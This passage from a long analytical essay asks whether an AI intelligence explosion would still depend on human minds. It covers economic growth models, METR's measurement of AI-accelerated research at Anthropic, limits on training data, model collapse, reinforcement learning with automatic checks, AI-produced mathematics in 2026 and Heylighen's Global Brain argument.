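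Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI takes over tasks using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system succeeds at on half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines that trend with the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite and concludes that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. He attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. His model includes only the software share because it holds the computers fixed.

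An explosion requires his measures of capability and efficiency both to be above 1. He gets 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Even if σ were zero, his formula would still put capability at about 1.35. Because all the inputs are uncertain, he then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values and counted what happened:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Explosion | 49% |
| Efficiency too slow, capability fast enough | 37% |
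| Capability too slow, efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Both too slow | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. In the third row, which matters most for the human contribution, people's remaining tasks were the only obstacle in 7 per cent of the draws. Far more often, the obstacle was that AI research labour did not become cheap enough fast enough, and linking people to the machines would not change that.

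The result depends heavily on the assumption in Tadepalli's formula that the human-only share of research tasks can keep shrinking towards zero. If machines can never do some of the hardest tasks, perhaps choosing what to investigate, that share would stop falling and the ceiling would stop rising. METR's tasks all have measured completion times, and it's hard to see how one would time the decision to abandon a whole line of research. The model therefore shows that people need not be a bottleneck if automation continues as it has, but it can't rule out that some tasks will always need people.

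### Bottlenecks that human minds would not relieve

Research also needs experiments. To test an idea for training AI systems, a laboratory usually has to train one, which ties up expensive chips for hours or weeks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that never fed directly into a product.

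Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace extra computing power. Their σ compares research computing with "cognitive labor", so it differs from the σ that compares people with machines. In their baseline model, thinking and computing power were strong substitutes, so more thinking could make up for fewer chips. In an alternative model, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest AI systems, σ was close to zero, so the supply of chips would mostly limit what even a huge number of automated researchers could do.

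Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings on which model is right inconclusive. They suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of staff and computing power to measure how much each contributes, which they note would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

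If chips are the limit, adding human minds would help only if people picked better experiments than the machines did, and so wasted fewer chips. Otherwise they would only add cognitive labour, which depends on the same experiments whether it comes from humans or machines. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental computing, so it may be more favourable to an explosion than a complete model would be.

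Cunningham and colleagues add reasons why a real acceleration might fizzle out:

- Data may run short, since some researchers think that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data.
- AI may improve one part of training quickly while another part stays slow and comes to dominate the cost.
- Some improvements have a natural limit. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

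They also list human labour as a bottleneck, in case AI continues to lack research taste, meaning a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. No other bottleneck on their list directly supports an argument for keeping people in the loop.

#### Weak links across the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the whole economy. They call the slow tasks weak links because those tasks limit total output. They find that, on individual tasks in the American economy, the productivity of machines and other capital has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put the gap at 5 points or more, but it compared slightly different quantities, and Jones and Tonetti still warn that their numbers may change. Automation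 raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they estimate that it explains about half of past growth.

Decades of rapidly improving machines did not cause explosive economic growth, because the remaining tasks still took human time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix. Computers do this extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that hold back overall output.

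*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes one of Jones and Tonetti's projections, in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30 per cent a year by then, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. Both sides accept that weak links limit growth but disagree about how long those links will last.

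An economy also has many more weak links than an AI laboratory. Software can improve itself before machines can cut hair or lay bricks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think the narrow kind is more likely to accelerate first, especially in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Jones and Tonetti's slow economy could coexist with a fast intelligence explosion, at least for a time.

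### How strong the loop is now

Tadepalli asks where present trends lead. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is already. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power, and they measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score built from many tests. The acceleration occurs if the product of three numbers is above 1:

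1. The return to research, r, which they set at 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort that one extra ECI point brings.
3. The number of ECI points that a given proportional improvement in algorithms brings, which they put at about 6.5.

The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or roughly 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. On this calculation, the loop would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

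They have almost no direct evidence for that number, so they make a rough calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold.

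Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration was probably not under way. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest gains may well be larger. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

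The calculation doesn't require knowing how much of the research people still do. If people were holding the work back, an extra point of AI capability would raise research effort by less, and the second number would fall. Tracking that number over several generations of models could reveal a human bottleneck, but by itself this would not be enough to tell a shortage of human judgement from a shortage of chips.

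### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it was handing a growing share of AI development to its AI systems, but that full self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. In September 2026 it followed with an index of how much of its research AI leads. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

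"Led" here means led under human supervision, and Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous on any subset it measured. The company rated the tasks with its own models and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check individual tasks. Claude also helps with much of the other 74 per cent of the work, so 74 per cent would be far too high a value for the human share in the growth equation, if the two are comparable at all.

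OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A success rate that includes those tasks measures people and machines working together, and some of the tasks might have failed without human intervention.

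Agents did worse when tested on complete research projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one project with an OpenAI model gave much the same result. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the agents clearly got further with the engineering than with producing research that experts would accept.

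There is some evidence that AI judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of how human researchers and Claude chose the next step in AI research projects. Models from 2025 made better choices than the researchers about 50 per cent of the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Making these choices is closer to research taste than programming is, though it is still easier than deciding which project to pursue.

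#### What researchers say about their own productivity

Many of the larger numbers come from asking people how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they created with AI. It asked about value because speed can mislead. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of days, but without AI they might never have built it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

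Kwa (2026), an estimate by one METR researcher, starts instead from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Programming is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

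These reports matter because companies have used them to assess risk. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at this sort of estimate. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it. The growth equation supports that objection, since it allows progress to speed up before the human share reaches zero.

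#### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement came in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff interviews and to data on Anthropic's training methods, computing power and unreleased models' results. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

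METR's public report centres on estimates such as Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

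Most of that help came from AI assisting people. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part, with "some signs" that they would soon play a larger one. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions in a reply in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and noted that, according to METR, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

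According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the most capable internal model gave a higher figure, saying that on average they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. If both figures were right, the arithmetic of the 5 per cent example would explain the gap. If work that took about 45 per cent of the original time gets no faster, speeding up the rest 12 times only doubles the overall speed. Some of that 45 per cent could be human judgement, but the staff were rating all their own work, so much of it would have to be something else, such as waiting for experiments to finish. A simpler explanation is that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

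Twice the pace is not yet a self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic was still adding chips during this period, and the definition used by Cunningham and colleagues depends on what would happen if it stopped. The index may also overstate the models' abilities, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

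Mowshowitz passes on an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd's extrapolation extends a curve that covers only months and assumes the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident it had them right.

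## Recorded human thought as the raw material of AI

Even if AI systems did all the research at a company such as Anthropic, they would still depend on human writing, because they learned to do research from it. If an intelligence explosion needs a steady supply of new human writing, it will need human minds for as long as it lasts, but if existing writing is enough, people may already have made their contribution.

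### What a language model takes from people

To train a language model, a company collects text from public web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and reference works such as Wikipedia. Software removes duplicates and much of the junk, then cuts the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token the author wrote a little more probable at each position, and repeats this trillions of times.

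A trained model is far smaller than the text it learned from. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is about 60 terabytes of text, while the model's eight billion numbers fit into 16 gigabytes. Models can reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that appear often on the web, but most of the text could not fit. The model mainly retains patterns, such as how sentences end, what usually makes a tap drip, and how a proof by contradiction usually goes.

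A model trained on a plumber's forum answer about a tap learns from one product of the plumber's thinking. It has none of the plumber's unwritten experience with other taps, and it doesn't change if the plumber later realises that the answer was wrong.

Companies also use living people to score a model's answers, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. These workers participate in the training, though a company can also record their ratings and reuse them later without the workers.

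### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) treat this dependence on people as the central fact about large models. They argue that these models belong with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that other people have gathered.

Their most helpful comparison is with a market price. The price of copper condenses what thousands of miners, builders and traders know, though none of them understands the whole industry. Nobody mistakes the price for an intelligent being. A large model condenses human writing in a similar way. It loses detail but lets people rearrange the material, for example by turning a plain argument into flowery prose. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants.

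If this is right, a language model could not start an intelligence explosion by itself. Farrell and colleagues say that making large models bigger will not turn them into intelligent agents. They add that imitation is pointless without innovation, so somebody has to keep discovering things for the technology to pass on. Farrell wrote in August 2025, in a post quoted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), that the view "pushes Singularity thinking to one side". He and Shalizi held the same view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

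Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle innovate, investigating the world and forming new goals, since human brains do so. But they claim that large models are not such systems.

The best reply is that the source of knowledge does not determine what a person or model can do with it. A physicist who learned everything from books and lectures may still discover something that none of them contain. To rule out an intelligence explosion, Farrell and colleagues need the stronger claim that a large model can only rearrange what people have already worked out.

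That claim had some support as late as October 2025, when an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that GPT-5 had instead found existing solutions that the maintainer of a website about Erdős's problems had missed, which a very good library catalogue could also do. But companies also train models using reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which is different from summarising text. How far this training can take a model matters both to the reply and to the argument that AI progress will stop when the text runs out.

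### "No more human text, no more progress"

This argument makes three assumptions:

1. AI companies will soon have used all the suitable text that people have written.
2. Text written by models cannot replace it.
3. Models need more text in order to keep improving.

The conclusion needs all three of them.

#### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growing size of training datasets with an estimate of all the public text people have produced. In a version revised in 2024, they forecast that the datasets would be about as large as this stock of text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. This would happen slightly earlier if companies "overtrained" their models, giving a small model more text than is strictly efficient so that it will be cheaper to run. Their central estimate of the stock was about 300 trillion tokens,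 but they thought it could be from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The forecast period has begun, but it is hard to tell whether the text has run out because most leading companies don't publish the size of their datasets. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, an eighth of the central estimate, including some text written by other models. METR's tentative finding of no data bottleneck at Anthropic suggests any shortage is not yet serious.

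Even if the forecast is right about the date, it doesn't predict that progress will stop then. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that companies could use text generated by models (synthetic data), transfer what models learn in fields with plenty of data to fields with little, or find ways for models to learn more from each token.

#### Training models on the output of models

The main evidence against synthetic data comes from Shumailov and colleagues' paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They further trained a small language model from Meta, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages from those articles and trained the next generation on the continuations. They repeated this for several generations, testing each model on real Wikipedia text.

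The models became steadily worse at predicting the real text. In one example, a passage about medieval church towers had become, by the ninth generation, a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Shumailov and colleagues call this degradation "model collapse". Rare material disappears first, and later the output barely resembles the original.

Rare material can be lost through bad luck in sampling. Suppose one sentence in a thousand contains some unusual fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact. If each new model trains only on the previous one's output, no later model can then learn it.

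How much this matters depends on whether the synthetic text replaces the human text or is added to it. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data in each generation, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In one set of experiments, each generation's output replaced the earlier data, and in the other it was added to the earlier data, including the original human data. Replacement made the models worse, while accumulation prevented collapse in models of text, images and molecules. They also proved that, for a simple statistical model, the error after n generations is n times the first generation's error under replacement, but at most about 1.64 times that error under accumulation.

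Accumulation is the more realistic case, since nobody is going to delete the existing human text, but it doesn't remove every problem. Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that if even 1 per cent of a dataset is poor synthetic data, adding more data of the same mixture can stop helping. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures. Replacing about a third of the web text with versions rephrased by a model made training several times faster, but training only on textbook-style text written by a model gave worse results.

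So synthetic text can stretch the supply of human writing a long way if people keep the originals and control the quality. But rephrasing a web page adds no discoveries to it. To make discoveries, a model needs some way to tell whether its new ideas are right.

#### Learning from results

The clearest case of learning without human examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google DeepMind described in 2017. It started with only the rules and played at random. At each turn it searched through possible continuations, which gave it a better move than its neural network alone would have picked. It then trained the network to predict both that move and the eventual winner, and the improved network made the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also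 trained a similar network on human games, which was better at predicting human experts' moves but played worse than AlphaGo Zero.

Go differs from most subjects in that even random play gives a program something to learn from. Two players who move at random will still finish a game, and one of them will win. A program that typed at random would take practically forever to produce its first correct proof. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10^94 possible sequences of only twenty tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

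Language models get around this by starting from human text. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in 2025 from a model that had already learned from trillions of tokens of text. It gave the model mathematics and programming problems, checked the answers with software, and rewarded the correct ones, without showing it any worked examples of human reasoning. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 per cent.

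DeepSeek still had to supply the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model make up its own. It wrote short programs and then tried to predict a program's output, work backwards from an output to a possible input, or reconstruct a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Running the program showed whether the answer was right. The model earned no reward for setting problems it always or never solved, and the most for setting those it solved only occasionally. A model with seven billion parameters gained about ten percentage points on average across mathematics and programming tests, and scored slightly higher than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

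The "zero" in these names means less than it did for AlphaGo Zero. Zhao and colleagues used no human problems during reinforcement learning, but they started with a model already trained on an enormous amount of human code.

Models can also turn their successes into training data. OpenAI built an early system that did this for Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems* quotes the company as saying that each new proof became training data, which helped the system prove harder and harder statements. The computer rejects incorrect proofs, so this is much safer than training on everything a model writes.

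### Whether practice adds anything new

Practice with automatic checks clearly raises scores. Researchers disagree about whether this practice gives a model new abilities or only helps the model use the abilities it picked up from human text more reliably.

Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models usually solved more.

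For example, suppose that before training, a model solves each of two problems on 1 per cent of its attempts. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time but no longer finds the solution to the second.

| | Expected score with 1 attempt | Expected score with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful, even though it can solve fewer problems.

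One reply is that allowing many attempts overstates the original model's ability, because it sometimes reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. When Wen and colleagues (2025) also required sound reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage on some tests even with many attempts. Another reply is that Yue and colleagues studied training that was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on more varied problems, and it learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

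That result is good evidence of a new ability but not proof, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. The difference between a new ability and a rarely successful one may also matter less than it seems to. Finding the right idea once in a thousand tries is useless if nobody can tell which try it was. With a reliable check, the rare success can become part of the next round of training, and the model then succeeds routinely.

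A model that imitates people need not be limited by their mistakes. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and it played at a level of about 1500. Weak players make different mistakes, so choosing the most common move in each position can filter out individual errors, much as a vote would. This doesn't help when everyone overlooks the same idea, as is usual with an unsolved problem.

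### What machines can check

If checks can replace human examples, the need for people depends on which kinds of work have good checks.

| Work | What a machine can check | What people still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | Who won | Nothing inside the game |
| Mathematics in Lean | Whether each step follows | Whether the formal statement matches the question, and whether the result matters |
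| Programming | Whether the program passes its tests | Whether the tests cover what users need |
| AI research | Whether a new method improves a chosen score | Whether the score measures the right thing, and what to work on |
| Experimental science | Measurements, often slowly | What the measurements mean |
| Law, policy and literature | Little beyond form and citations | Most of what makes the work good |

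Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes how OpenAI prepared a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, using general methods meant to work on tasks that are hard to check. Google used more human material for its 2025 entry. According to its announcement, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), it gave the model good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. Companies also use one model to grade another's written work, but the grader still relies on recorded human judgement because it learned its standards from human writing and ratings.

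### The mathematics of 2026

Unsolved math problems are a good test of the claim that models cannot go beyond the human record. An answer that nobody knows isn't in the training data, and Lean can check a proof without anyone having to trust the model.

#### Epoch AI's Erdős problems

The research organisation Epoch AI introduced such a test in September 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, whose website lists Erdős's problems, chose the ones he found most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the resulting 68 conjectures, which an AI system has to prove or disprove in Lean. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours.

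| | Solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fixed budget | 2 |
| Each of four other models, fixed budget | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, across all of Epoch AI's attempts | 5 |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the five solutions cost over $220,000 in total, mostly because of failed attempts. Some successes were cheap and repeatable. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 each. Epoch AI concluded that such breakthroughs were real but still fairly uncommon.

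The scores may be low partly because writing proofs in Lean takes a lot of work. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in the year, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

Five solutions are enough to refute the claim that a language model can only retrieve answers people have already found, but they don't show that it can solve problems without human mathematics. The models had no internet access during the test, so Epoch AI gave them a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). *FrontierMath Erdős* also reports that many of the 17 conjectures were resolved at the same time, when OpenAI published a much larger set of results in October.

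#### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 per cent. Full solutions would then make up about 6 per cent of the problems attempted. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

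Experts have not yet checked most of this work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, after a sign error ruined the argument in one and the construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, the same share as in October. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but worried that the remaining proofs, which no computer had checked, could contain serious errors.

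A Lean proof is strong evidence, but only for the statement written in Lean. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explained when OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, a mathematician still has to confirm that this statement is the one the open problem asks about. Two other OpenAI announcements show why this matters:

- In September the company published a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thought the Lean proof was probably still a correct solution.
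- In October the company said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official description of the prize problem specifically excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI had proved.

The results seem to vary in originality. Experts told Scientific American that two of the August results used ideas from recent human papers without properly citing them. But Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution to an earlier Erdős problem that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. The best-known October result, on the Riemann zeta function, falls somewhere in between. The manuscript says it makes two existing methods compatible, but mathematicians had been trying to prove something of the kind for generations.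 People combine existing methods too, so this is hardly a reason to deny that the result is new.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

That October result was a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library checked all 17 million lines and certified both the statement and the proof.

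Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, produced with Claude, drew on both his own work and earlier mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One technique in that proof does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he does not yet fully understand them. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays comments by the mathematician Ana Caraiani, who called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people had built.

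Caraiani is right about where the proof came from, but this doesn't mean the next proof will need new human structures. Once a result is in Lean, other machines can use it whether or not anybody understands it. Four other manuscripts in OpenAI's October release already cite the proof's result on the zeta function.

### The human record at the start and afterwards

Language models needed recorded human thought to get started. Every system that produced these proofs first learned from human writing, and without it there would have been almost no correct attempts to reward. This doesn't show that AI could only have started this way. Evolution produced human intelligence without written records to learn from, and AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, though Go is much narrower than mathematics.

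The case that AI needs a continuing supply of new human text is much weaker. In mathematics and programming, models can produce new material, check it and learn from what passes. They still use existing human papers, but those can be reused. AI companies publish little about how they obtain their best results, so outsiders cannot tell how much new human writing or rating went into the latest models. A company could test whether new human text is needed by training only on human text from before a certain date and seeing whether progress stalled.

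Living people may be harder to replace as judges. In December 2026 Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* relayed a New Scientist report that outside researchers, among them Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, had noticed that a proof in one of OpenAI's papers also settled a harder problem about the limits of computer circuits. Nobody had asked the model to solve that problem, and it took people to see that the result mattered. But several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the October problems itself, because the questions were so specialised or went against what experts believed. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, machines are also starting to take over the choice of questions from people, at least in the field where answers are easiest to check.

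## The claim that only a network of people and machines can become superhuman

A machine that learned from human books and can check its own proofs may still lack contact with the world outside its computer. This problem is central to Francis Heylighen's *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), one of the 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. Heylighen argued that a machine on its own will never become superhuman, and that only a worldwide network of people and computers can. Of the well-known arguments, his is the closest to a claim that an intelligence explosion requires human minds.

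### Heylighen's argument

The title refers to a thought experiment in which a scientist keeps a brain alive in a tank and feeds it signals through wires. Heylighen thought that people who expected a singularity had something similar in mind: a program that sits inside a computer, works on its own design and gets cleverer. His case against this runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence depends on rich, fast, two-way interaction with the world.
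2. A closed system that improves itself, with nothing new coming in, settles at a point where further rounds change nothing.
3. To keep improving, a system therefore needs senses to take in what is happening, a body to act with, and values that make some results better than others.
4. Machines on their own lack adequate senses, bodies and values.
5. People have all three, and networks connect people to one another and to computers.
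6. So superhuman intelligence can arise only in such a network, the Global Brain.

Pouring tea illustrates the first premise. You watch the level rise and slow the pour before the cup overflows. You don't have to calculate the flow in advance, because you can see how full the cup is as you pour. Supporters of "embodied cognition" think that most intelligence works like this and that even abstract reasoning grew out of it.

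Heylighen supports the second premise with two examples. In one, someone enters 16 on a pocket calculator and keeps pressing the square root key, and the display shows 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and so on towards 1. Starting from a million or from 0.0001 also leads to 1. Mathematicians call 1 a **fixed point** of this process because the square root of 1 is 1.

His other example is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions that a chip can run. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can translate itself. Suppose programmers write a new compiler that produces faster programs than their old one does. They translate it with the old one, so the new compiler itself runs slowly. When they use it to translate its own code, they get a faster version. If they translate the code again with that version, they get exactly the same program, because both versions follow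 the same rules, so the compiler can improve itself only once.

A network with people in it isn't closed in this way. For example, a farmer in Peru photographs a strange blight on her potatoes, a program matches the picture with others from Kenya, a plant scientist suggests a treatment, and the farmer tries it and reports what happened. The network has detected a problem, acted on it and learned from the result, although only the farmer handled the plants.

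Heylighen also conceded that the network may need individual humans less in the longer term. If so, "only" means that people are needed to start the growth of superhuman intelligence, but perhaps not to continue it.

### Chalmers's reply

In his reply, Chalmers listed Heylighen among seven commentators who were wholeheartedly sceptical of a singularity, and complained that four of them, including Heylighen, had not really engaged with his premises.

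Chalmers replied to the objection that intelligence needs a body by saying that his argument never equates intelligence with processing information. If intelligence does need a body and surroundings, he said, engineers can put the AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems. Or they can simulate a brain and its physical and cultural environment, which would take more computing than simulating the brain alone. He expected that people could simulate brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure and one more for the body and its surroundings.

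Chalmers found Heylighen's point about values more intriguing. Without values, a self-improving system might slow down and converge, as it would if it ran short of some resource. But according to Chalmers, the only reason Heylighen gave for thinking an AI would lack values was that values need a rich environment, so an AI in a rich environment would not have this problem.

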